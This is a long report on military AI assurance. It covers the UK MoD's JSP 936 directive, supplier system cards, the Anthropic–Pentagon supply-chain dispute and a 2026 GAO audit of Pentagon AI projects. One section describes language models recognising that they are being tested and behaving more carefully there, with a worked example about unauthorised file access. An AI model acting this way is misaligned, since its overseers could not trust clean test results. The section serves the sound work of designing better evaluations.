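The Ministry of Defence's view of explanations is closer to Wood's than to his critics'. It accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms, and holds that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". It still recommends that models provide suitable explanations and measures of uncertainty.

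After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. A model that learns to recognise a new class of trawler can get worse at recognising ferries, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Testing only on trawlers would not reveal this. The team must also show that the detector still works after a substantial change to the hardware it runs on, such as a new processor.

Once the drones are on patrol, the navy must monitor at an "appropriate" rate whether conditions are still inside the approved domain and whether the detector still performs acceptably. Wave height is easy to measure, but the detector's performance is harder because the drone flies on and nobody learns what most of the vessels were. Somebody therefore has to go back and identify a sample. If the detector starts to behave outside acceptable bounds, the navy must withdraw it until someone at the right level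 has reviewed it.

Contracts may not give the navy what it needs for this monitoring. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, finds that they do not yet include the monitoring rule. The directive binds the ministry's staff, but a company owes the navy only what its contract requires. Bought-in AI must still meet the same level of confidence as the ministry's own, so a team whose supplier will not hand over evidence has to produce it itself.

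### The yearly statements

Every year, the executive board of each main organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance based on "appropriate, auditable evidence". The statement uses the records of individual projects to support a claim about the whole organisation. If the navy's board states that its AI complies with policy, an auditor should be able to trace that claim to a list of projects, then to each project's rating and approver, and finally to the provenance records, test reports and monitoring logs.

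The directive contains no standard form for the statement, and the Ministry of Defence names nobody who has to check the evidence. The Second Permanent Secretary could accept every statement without reading it, and the ministry could hold auditable evidence that no auditor ever examines.

The same records can also support what ministers tell Parliament. Senior leaders must keep evidence of how they managed ethical risks, and the ministry's stated purpose is to assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that its AI is safe and complies with policy. A minister who tells Parliament that the ship detector is safe should therefore have recorded evidence to rely on as well as an official's word.

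### Secrecy

Staff must take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when they decide how much to show people. If they have "well-founded reasons" for not giving full visibility, the directive recommends, but does not require, that they find another way for those people to understand the system well enough. The Ministry of Defence gives no examples, but an allied captain who is not allowed to know how much detail a drone's camera can capture might accept error rates for each kind of weather, or a joint exercise, instead. The ministry counts allied forces among the groups who may need to understand a system, so staff might have to work out what the captain needs to know.

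Under a stricter rule, a model trained on classified data must take at least the same classification as the data. One likely reason is Dstl's warning that attackers can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. Staff must also consider a higher classification because of aggregation. For example, a thousand individually harmless pictures may together show where drones patrol.

If one in a hundred of the detector's training pictures is secret, the whole detector inherits that classification. Fewer people are then allowed to test it, they need secure computers to do so, and the navy will find it harder to give the detector to an ally. Engineers could train a second version without the secret pictures, but that would be a different model, and the first version's test results would not prove much about it.

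The Ministry of Defence's directive applies the inheritance rule to models but has no matching rule for test reports or error rates, so staff can presumably classify those by what they reveal. An ally might therefore be allowed to see how often the detector mistakes a ferry for a warship without being allowed to have the detector itself. Error rates for night fog would still be sensitive because they would interest an enemy.

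The public version of the directive replaces references to certain other internal rules with the words "extant internal policy" in brackets. The ministry says that this does not materially affect the content, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

### AI that crosses borders

The Ministry of Defence recognises that allies may develop AI, or use British AI, in ways that conflict with British policy. Its rules are stricter for using foreign AI than for sharing British AI. When Britain uses foreign AI or data, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets the ministry's ethical policy, and someone must provide a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. When Britain shares its own AI or data, in a coalition or as an export, the officer should be satisfied "as far as possible" that the recipient's use would be in line with that policy.

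The difference exists because the navy can refuse to switch on a foreign model but cannot supervise an ally's drones once it has handed over the detector. This explains why the ministry does not guarantee how recipients will behave, but not why the check is optional, since the ministry could always require an officer to ask what the ally intends and file the answer.

The import rule has a different weakness. The directive does not specify what evidence is enough, so an officer could be "satisfied" by a thick file or by a telephone call. It also leaves unclear whether Britain or the ally writes the statement. If the ally will not disclose its training data, the British officer has to rely on a substitute, possibly the ally's own summary.

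Britain may soon have to put this rule into practice. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two agreements. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. In September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, intended partly to help the two countries' forces work together.

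The import rule covers data as well as models, so British officers must be satisfied with the Ukrainian data. The provenance rule also requires a record from the point of collection, which may be a drone in combat. Ukrainian crews under fire may not have recorded everything a British auditor would need. Where records are missing, the British team would have to assess and manage the extra risk, as with any other rule it cannot meet.

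The difficulty with the United States is Britain's dependence on its technology. Cole and Wilkinson expect this dependence to continue, and report that some British policymakers already worry about it. If the fleet cannot do without an American model, the officer who has to be satisfied with it will probably accept it. The two countries may also mean different things by responsible AI, now that the Pentagon has redefined the term without mentioning its 2020 principles.

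Britain says it will always apply its own legal and ethical framework to AI it uses abroad. It looks partly to NATO for common standards, and NATO's review board is developing a certification standard. But the Ministry of Defence says how to align ethics and technology with partners is "a live discussion".

### What the officers reported

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the officers' first round of statements. Seventeen organisations had appointed an officer by October 2025, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The officers are supposed to make sure that other people build, test and certify AI properly and that serious risks reach someone senior.

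Several organisations had built the directive's requirements into their existing assurance procedures, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Most knew well what AI they had, according to the Ministry of Defence, and a minority were not using any yet. The ministry calls the effort "formative". In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem. Organisations also complained of inconsistent contract terms, and some knew too little about AI to be good customers.

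Part of the remedy is a community of practice, a standing group of practitioners who share methods, templates and lessons without having to disclose particular systems. The senior officers take part in one, and the Defence AI Centre, which gives the Ministry of Defence technical guidance, runs related groups for working-level staff. A group of experts from industry and universities has also shared examples of how others govern AI. The ministry also favours placing junior AI officers in military units to pass on guidance and report incidents, much as safety officers do.

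A community of practice suits a secretive institution. The Submarine Delivery Agency can give the Army a useful contract clause without revealing what it bought, but the Army doesn't learn whether the agency's system works. The community can help all its members produce better evidence, though someone still has to examine that evidence.

Outsiders learn less than the officers do. The Ministry of Defence presents the report as part of its commitment to transparency, but the report does not give the number of AI systems in use, how many have each risk rating or how many have been refused or halted. Its closing summary promises action on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. The report also claims that governance across the ministry matches the level of AI activity. This is hard to reconcile with the shortage of skilled people, because if the organisations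 lack people who can judge AI, they may also lack people who can judge whether its governance is adequate.

### Part 2 and the two-year review

The ministry planned to write Part 2, the guidance, during 2024, and at least some of it exists. *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl's help, lists an ethical risk assessment toolkit as Part 2 and notes that the public cannot currently obtain it. The public can therefore read that the ship detector must have a risk rating, but cannot read the detailed guidance on how the navy should determine it.

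Some practical guidance is public, including the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026. Whittaker describes it in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon. The handbook has templates for documenting models and systems, and a map of the assurance process that shows what evidence teams need and when they should escalate a problem. Its part on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

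The directive is due for review at least every two years, and version 1.1 was two years old in November 2026. The ministry does not appear to have published a successor. CSIS treats the directive as current, and an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, cites version 1.1 as the British rule in force. The ministry may have reviewed the text privately and left it unchanged, but if so, it has not told people outside the ministry who are trying to follow the rules.

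### Whether the ministry grades itself

The navy's board vouches for the navy's projects in a statement to the Second Permanent Secretary, who also approves the riskiest projects. The same official chaired the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel until at least February 2025, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025). The panel included academics and other outsiders, but the ministry describes it as advisory, with no decision-making powers. It held its tenth meeting that February and its eleventh in December, which the ministry's chief scientific adviser chaired.

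*MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, an article by the British campaign group Drone Wars, quotes evidence that panel member Mariarosaria Taddeo gave to a House of Lords committee before the directive appeared. She thought the panel too weak, saying that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback, and that "more should be done". The Ministry of Defence has since reported that the panel also reviewed real cases and suggested good practice from elsewhere, and that most of the ministry's organisations have sought outside challenge. These are improvements, though the ministry still chooses whom to ask and what to show them.

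The government's formal answer to the Lords committee was less helpful. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reports that the government said it was already acting responsibly and that the committee's call for caution "mirrors" the ministry's approach. Repeating the claim does not help people who want to check it. A better defence is that the ministry has written down, in unusual detail, what its staff must do and what evidence they must keep. Most of the rules are sound, and a parliamentary auditor with the right clearances would have much to inspect.

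Events in 2026 have made the criticism more pressing. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced the ethics panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and that ministers have given Taskforce RAID, a £100 million effort to speed up military AI, "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The exemptions are serious if those controls include JSP 936, but matter much less for safety if they cover only spending approvals. The ministry could easily clarify which controls are exempted.

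In November, a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This does not necessarily breach the directive, which exempts low-risk office tools and requires staff to label documents made with AI, which they can do without a central register. But without a register, a board that wanted to confirm that its staff were labelling their documents would have to find the documents first.

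*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about implementation. The ministry can point out that the directive already requires a good deal of testing, but it has a poor answer on implementation because it publishes so little about what its staff have done. It could release the number of projects at each risk rating and the number halted, from which an enemy would learn almost nothing. It could also let an outsider with security clearance examine the evidence behind a few statements each year.

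## System cards for AI bought from outside suppliers

A ministry that buys a ship detector has to ask the supplier for evidence that it could have collected itself while building one. The supplier holds the training images, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its outputs) and all the test results, including the bad ones. It may have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. A rival could copy a good dataset, and the firms that licensed the images may forbid their release. JSP 936 holds bought-in AI to the same standard as the British ministry's own, so the buyer needs some way to find out what it is getting.

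In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a system card for AI bought from outside suppliers, a standard document that records a system's purpose, data, tests, limits and risks. They wrote the paper for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, after interviewing 28 people from government, industry and universities. They had intelligence agencies and similar bodies in mind rather than the armed forces, but a navy buying a ship detector also has to assess a system that someone else built.

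Many developers already publish model cards, which serve the same purpose for a single model. One official complained to Powell and Oswald that people can "just write down an opinion" on them, and suppliers tend to promote the product instead of listing its faults. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 covers more than the model, but its loose structure makes omissions hard to notice. Full assurance cases press suppliers harder to support their claims, but they take a lot of work to write, and each has its own structure, so a buyer cannot easily compare two products. The Turing card is a compromise that has fixed headings and requires evidence under each one.

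### The six parts of the card

The first part of the card is a summary for senior people with little time. It gives the system's version and uses, how much of the organisation's work depends on it, and the names of those who fill in the card and those who judge it. Different people should do these two jobs.

The agency completes the second part, on mission and law, without the supplier. It records who will use the system and for what purpose, which uses are prohibited, and why a method without AI would not be enough. It also sets out the legal basis, including any limits a warrant places on the data. Powell and Oswald keep law separate from ethics because a lawful use can still be unethical.

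The third part covers the supply chain. The card names the organisation responsible for each stage, with a contact at each, and records where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from. Acceptable evidence includes dataset audits, site visit reports, and questionnaires on whether the supplier collected its data lawfully. The agency may also want to know who else the supplier sells to. One official called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with outside AI. Worries about copyright, also raised in the interviews, make suppliers less open about where their data came from, which helps to explain the official's concern.

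The fourth part covers performance and security. Suppliers must give performance results for the particular use, explain why they chose their measures, and break the results down by the conditions that matter. For security, they can offer reports from red teams (people hired to attack the system), proof that they followed recognised standards, and a list of remaining weaknesses. Powell and Oswald regard security as underdeveloped because many relevant standards were still drafts.

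The fifth part, on ethics, has four headings borrowed from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency: fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. They are placeholders, because the national security bodies had not agreed on principles of their own. Impact assessments and bias audits count as evidence here, but two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an entry under "empowerment" is good enough. The last part covers future staff training, error reports and updates, and the date of the next review.

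Powell and Oswald considered requiring the same tests for every system. That would make products easy to compare, but it works poorly for qualities such as fairness and would exclude sound evidence that a supplier had produced by another method. They preferred a short list of approved methods with guidance on choosing among them, but left the list to future work. The card therefore describes the kinds of evidence a supplier should provide but seldom specifies how much is enough. They also left open whether an agency should reject a supplier that will not reveal the source of its training data.

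The interviewees wanted a mixed group of reviewers, with technical, legal and ethical knowledge and some experience of the mission. Such people are scarce, and a board may hesitate to approve a system that none of its members fully understands. Most interviewees did not think independent oversight bodies were essential. Powell and Oswald point out that internal assessors may judge their own work too generously, and suggest seconding people from industry. This would add expertise, but an agency would have to keep secondees away from their own employer's products and probably from its competitors' too.

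### Making the supplier fill it in

A supplier has no general duty to complete the card. "Contract is king", a lawyer in law enforcement told Powell and Oswald, who list clauses that a buyer could include. These could allow the buyer or an independent auditor to carry out inspections and spot checks. The supplier would have to show where its data came from, disclose its accuracy and bias tests, and report and repair faults. After an accident, it would have to preserve a dated copy of the system, because a later update could destroy the evidence. Another clause could limit the supplier's use of the customer's data to improve its product.

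Some of these clauses can protect both sides. Under an escrow arrangement, for example, a trusted third party holds the code and data, and an auditor examines them without giving the buyer a copy. A supplier that refuses escrow could offer a warranty, a promise with legal consequences if it proves false. But a warranty mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and Powell and Oswald doubt that incomplete knowledge is good enough in national security.

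Amsterdam and the European Union have published model clauses that a British department could adapt to English law, but it would have to do so before signing a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a summary on the government's website, acknowledges that the assurance method relies on suppliers who may not want to share everything and requires considerable staff and expertise.

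### Part of a card, filled in

Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that finds aircraft in satellite images of airfields, so that its analysts know which images to open first. The supplier will install it on the agency's computers. Part of the card might look like this.

| Entry | What the card says | What the buyer can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The tool sorts images. Nobody may choose a target from its output alone. | Access settings and usage logs | That analysts really look at the images |
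| Training data | 200,000 images from two satellite companies, 2019 to 2024 | Licences, invoices and a sample of the images | That the list is complete and nobody tampered with the images |
| Starting model | A free vision model, which the supplier trained further | Whether that model exists and what its licence allows | What its original makers trained it on |
| Performance | The tool finds 94% of aircraft, and 91% of its marks are correct. | Both figures, on the agency's own images | How many versions the supplier tried before reporting these figures |
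| Security | A red team found two weaknesses, and the supplier fixed both. | The red team's report, and whether its attacks still work | That there is no hidden backdoor |
| Updates | The supplier will not change the tool without notice. | A digital fingerprint of the installed files | Little, unless the tool moves to the supplier's computers |

The performance entry is the easiest to check. The agency picks images in which its analysts have already counted 400 aircraft, and does not show the images to the supplier. The tool makes 380 marks, of which 340 are on aircraft. Its recall is therefore 85% (340 of 400 aircraft), and its precision is about 89% (340 of 380 marks). Precision is close to the supplier's figure, but recall is nine percentage points lower. With 400 aircraft, the gap in recall is unlikely to be due to chance, unless most of the aircraft were on a few unusual airfields.

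The supplier may have been honest but tested on images of desert airfields in clear weather, while half the agency's images show snow. The agency can then report both figures on the card, separate the snowy images from the rest, and ask the supplier for more training on snow. It should not hand over its images of the 400 aircraft for that training, or it will need a new test.

The card also has entries for precision and recall at several thresholds. The tool gives each possible aircraft a confidence score and marks those that score above a chosen threshold. With a low threshold, it misses few aircraft but wrongly marks more fuel trucks, and a high one has the opposite effect. A supplier could truthfully advertise recall from a low threshold and precision from a high one, although no single threshold achieves both.

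The claims in the right-hand column are harder to check because many are assurances that something is absent. A sample of a thousand images may expose a bad dataset, but it cannot show that the supplier left nothing off the list. The agency can reduce its dependence on such claims with a site visit, an auditor or a second supplier, but somebody eventually has to decide whether to accept the claims that it still cannot check.

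### The market for outside checks

An agency without the people to run these tests could pay a company to do it. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, studied how this works in Britain, using 15 interviews from late 2025. The intelligence agencies began early, when there were hardly any companies to hire, and still do most of the work themselves. GCHQ has released Bailo, its software for storing model cards and sending each through a technical review and a policy review. Interviewees said defence had "pockets of excellence" but that its AI assurance was immature overall. Several called outside help critical because the ministry is short of skilled staff.

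Buyers struggle to tell a good assurance company from a bad one because no certification scheme exists. Some don't know what evidence they could demand from a supplier, and others assume that anything the government has bought must already have passed its checks. The assurance companies often cannot see the training data or learn how the customer will use the system. Official guidance calls for them to check that AI is safe but doesn't define what counts as safe for a given use. Short contracts also give them little reason to invest in a specialised service. It is hard to blame either side, since the ministry cannot describe a secret operation to every firm that might bid, and companies need to know how a system will be used to design a test for it.

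One interviewee suggested that the government set the criteria and pass marks, the supplier or an outside company gather the evidence, and the government then validate the result with its own testers or hired ones. This seems sensible because the government decides how much risk is acceptable, but it still requires officials who know enough to set a good pass mark.

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) similarly conclude that states cannot simply accept suppliers' assurances and need either their own expertise or evaluators they trust. Their British example is the AI Model Arena, which the Ministry of Defence launched as a pilot in November 2025 to compare suppliers' models on the ministry's own benchmarks. Karner and colleagues note that such an arena is less useful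 for AI built into a larger machine.

Suppliers complain about how long all this takes. Goussac and Boulanin report that representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a parliamentary committee that AI products develop over weeks or months, while traditional military purchases take years. Long procedures can also deter firms that have many civilian customers. A growing number of suppliers offer AI as a service, with continuous updates, so there is no finished product to test once and accept.

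Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish their requirements, including acceptable error rates, documents and test methods. Suppliers could then design for them from the start instead of discovering them halfway through a negotiation. This would address much of the complaint about delay, though some error rates would presumably have to stay secret.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), American agencies were mostly failing to learn from earlier AI contracts. The auditors examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, including the Department of Defense. None of the four systematically collected lessons about matters such as data rights or testing terms, because their policies did not require it. Officials told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

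Maven is a Pentagon programme that searches imagery for possible targets, which people then assess. The department first funded it without clear requirements in order to move quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold the vendors to their weekly deliverables, and began adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also held a two-day meeting on data rights, but still wanted more training on the subject afterwards.

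The government's disaster agency had a tool more like the aircraft finder, which assessed building damage in aerial images. The agency could not share the tool's outputs with some federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the agreement. Its staff noticed that the model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in the training images. They told the vendor but did not document this, so a colleague using the tool in another state might not have known. The agency extended the arrangement for another year but has since retired the tool.

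In another purchase, the same agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, so it could not require the vendor to test the product after the award. Buyers can easily avoid such mistakes if they have a good clause to copy. The four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons and send them to a shared government repository. GAO also cites White House guidance that a buyer's independent test data should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor, as with the 400 aircraft.

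### What buyers can inspect in a general-purpose model

The aircraft finder does one task, but a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, can summarise reports, write code and suggest plans. The supplier cannot test every use a military will find for it. The buyer has to fill in the performance entry separately for each use, because good results on summaries are weak evidence of how well the model plans.

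Often the model runs on computers the buyer does not control. The buyer can then read the supplier's published system card, send the model test questions and record the answers, but normally cannot examine the training data or the filters that block certain requests. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that a supplier may update the model or its filters and so change which requests the model refuses and what errors it makes. A buyer needs a contractual right to keep using a tested version and to return to it if an update causes problems.

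Wei and Shu propose that the state own everything around the model. The state's software would record the model's version, the prompts and what people did with the answers, giving investigators an audit trail that does not depend on the supplier. It would also let the military replace one company's model with another's. Wei and Shu report no experiments and keep the inner workings of their design secret, so readers cannot check how well it would work.

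Some companies release their models' weights for anyone to download. A military can run such a model on its own computers, keep the version fixed and test it as often as it likes. It still has to rely on what the developer says about the training data.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how a customer uses its model. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises an appeals court's account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic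 three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. There is a good case for this, because the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and an elected government answers for their actions in a way that a company does not. Wei and Shu warn that when a military has built its work around one model, the supplier can narrow its terms or withdraw the service, and that even the possibility gives the supplier bargaining power.

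*U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. There is also a good case for Anthropic's position, since companies commonly attach conditions to what they sell, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Anthropic argued that the designation went much further than buying elsewhere, and was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority.

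The courts have so far split, partly because the department relied on two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled against one, which the judge considered "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

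Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation. On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

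The dispute was about permitted uses, but it also affects access to evidence. A supplier might prohibit a use because it hasn't shown that the model is reliable enough for it, or because it objects to that use however well the model performs. A card should record the reason, since better tests could remove only the first kind of restriction. Suppliers may also become less frank about a model's limits if they fear that stating one will lose them a customer. Buyers who fear losing access to a model have more reason to demand one they can run themselves.

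When the military replaces an AI model, it also has to replace the evidence it holds about that model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. The department therefore needs new test results for every use it has moved. The public has few ways to check whether the department has them. The news site The Intercept had to sue even to obtain records of the military's contracts with the big AI companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

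### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike the aircraft finder, which processes a test image like any other, a large language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as a suspiciously tidy set of files. Some models write in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its results will make it look more careful than it is in service.

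Suppose a military wants to know how often a model working as an agent opens files it has no permission to read. Testers run 300 trials and see no violations, which would ordinarily put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1%, as with the ship detector. But in 270 of the trials, the model recognised that it was being tested. Only the other 30 resemble real work in this respect, and 30 trials without a violation give an upper bound of about 9.5%. The testers may not know which 30 these are, because a model can recognise a test without its output showing this.

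If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result no longer shows whether it respects permissions in general or only during tests. The model might still behave the same way elsewhere, and if it mentions its suspicion, it gives the testers useful information. Recognition matters most for tests of conduct. It matters less for tests of ability, because a model that translates a difficult document correctly has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

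Buyers can make tests harder for the model to recognise by building them from real military records, which suppliers usually don't have. They can also run the model alongside staff for a few weeks without acting on its output. The most dependable precaution is to rely less on the model's behaviour, for instance by using separate software to block access to the forbidden files. Powell and Oswald's January 2024 template has no entry for whether a model recognises tests. A buyer could add one to the performance section to record how often the model's output mentioned a test and whether its behaviour changed when it did.

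## The 2026 congressional audit of the Pentagon's AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checks for Congress whether the US military follows its own rules. A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill required GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. GAO published its findings on 14 October 2026, two years after the auditors began work.

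### The rules

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defence issued a memo with six "foundational tenets" for putting the department's 2020 ethical principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, how those systems are developed and bought, the requirements they must meet, staff training, and cooperation with allies, companies and universities. The department's 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to various offices. GAO reports that one of the first lines of effort completed was for each component (a service, agency or command) to designate or hire someone to lead on responsible AI.

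The tenets are less binding than the British directive, which contains compulsory rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". An auditor can therefore report that a project has departed from the tenets, but would find it hard to call that a breach.

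Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, does bind the department. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review. GAO asked in its survey about the tenets, which apply to far more systems than the directive does.

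### Ten projects out of at least 378

GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, lists the components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

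The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these answers:

| Subject | Answers | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step. In their guidance, nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. | Whether any of these bodies has ever changed or stopped a project |
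| Requirements | Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. | How many tenets the remaining projects covered |
| Monitoring | Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Three did not know. | What the monitors would measure, and who would act on it |
| Risks in operation | Six had identified some. Four had not. | How hard the four had looked |

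The answers about requirements are the most worrying, because requirements determine what a contractor must build. If nobody requires the ship detector to log its labels, the supplier has no reason to pay for logging, and an investigator may later have no logs to examine. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. That is a good reason for not having a monitoring plan yet, but a weaker one for not having requirements, which a team normally writes early and which cost more to add later.

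Six teams said they had found risks in using their systems, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since careful teams do find risks. The four teams that said they had found none may have had harmless projects, or may not have looked for risks.

Bot Mutiny also reports that the Marine Corps complained that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work presumably takes place. The Air Force complained that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, a problem that system cards are meant to solve.

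GAO warns that the ten cases cannot show how common these findings are. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if the auditors had picked ten of the 378 at random, a finding in four of them would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 74%. They instead took one project from each component, so the Army and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency count equally, however many projects each has.

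The answers also came from officials involved in the projects, who have some reason to make the projects look good, so their unflattering answers are more believable than their flattering ones. An official who admits not knowing whether anyone will monitor a system is probably telling the truth, but a "yes" could mean anything from a staffed monitoring team to a line in a plan.

### A council that did not meet and seven empty posts

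The findings about the department's central oversight do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components have been able to compare problems and methods since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during that period. The Air Force, for example, had trouble obtaining other components' practices while building its own governance structure, Bot Mutiny reports.

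The survey took place almost entirely during this gap, so some of the answers may reflect an unusually bad period for coordination. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

The Responsible AI Division, the part of CDAO that runs the programme, is short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three, or one for every 126 reported AI projects. This ratio slightly overstates the office's workload, because the 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the components and has CDAO guide them. Three people are enough to write that guidance, but too few to check whether 378 projects follow it.

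CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had made CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts argued such a change could signal less attention to AI and "create new bureaucratic barriers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting second-in-command, said the change let the office "move much more quickly" (Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026)). Both could be right, since an office can deliver new tools faster while its oversight staff shrinks.

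By April 2026, four years after the department published its plan, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still unfinished. Appointing a lead for responsible AI counts as one line, and so does a much larger task, so the 35 finished lines could represent well over or well under half of the work.

#### The recommendations

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. The department agreed to both new recommendations in an email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, though eight days is little time to write a charter or hire seven people.

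The department's record gives some reason for doubt. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had not sent GAO a further update. However, GAO accepted that the department had met another recommendation by creating a process to review its AI strategy every year. In June 2026 the department's inspector general also opened an evaluation to follow up on AI recommendations (DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026)).

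Neither of the new recommendations deals directly with the four projects without matching requirements or the three without a known monitoring plan. A better-staffed division might find and fix such cases, but the department could satisfy GAO completely and leave those seven answers as they are. (Some may come from the same project.)

### Auditing an organisation and auditing a system

GAO's review mostly examined process rather than the systems' behaviour. The auditors asked whether the department had assigned duties, written guidance, hired people and held meetings. They did not set out to measure, for example, how often the target-recognition project mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, and that rate cannot be estimated from their findings.

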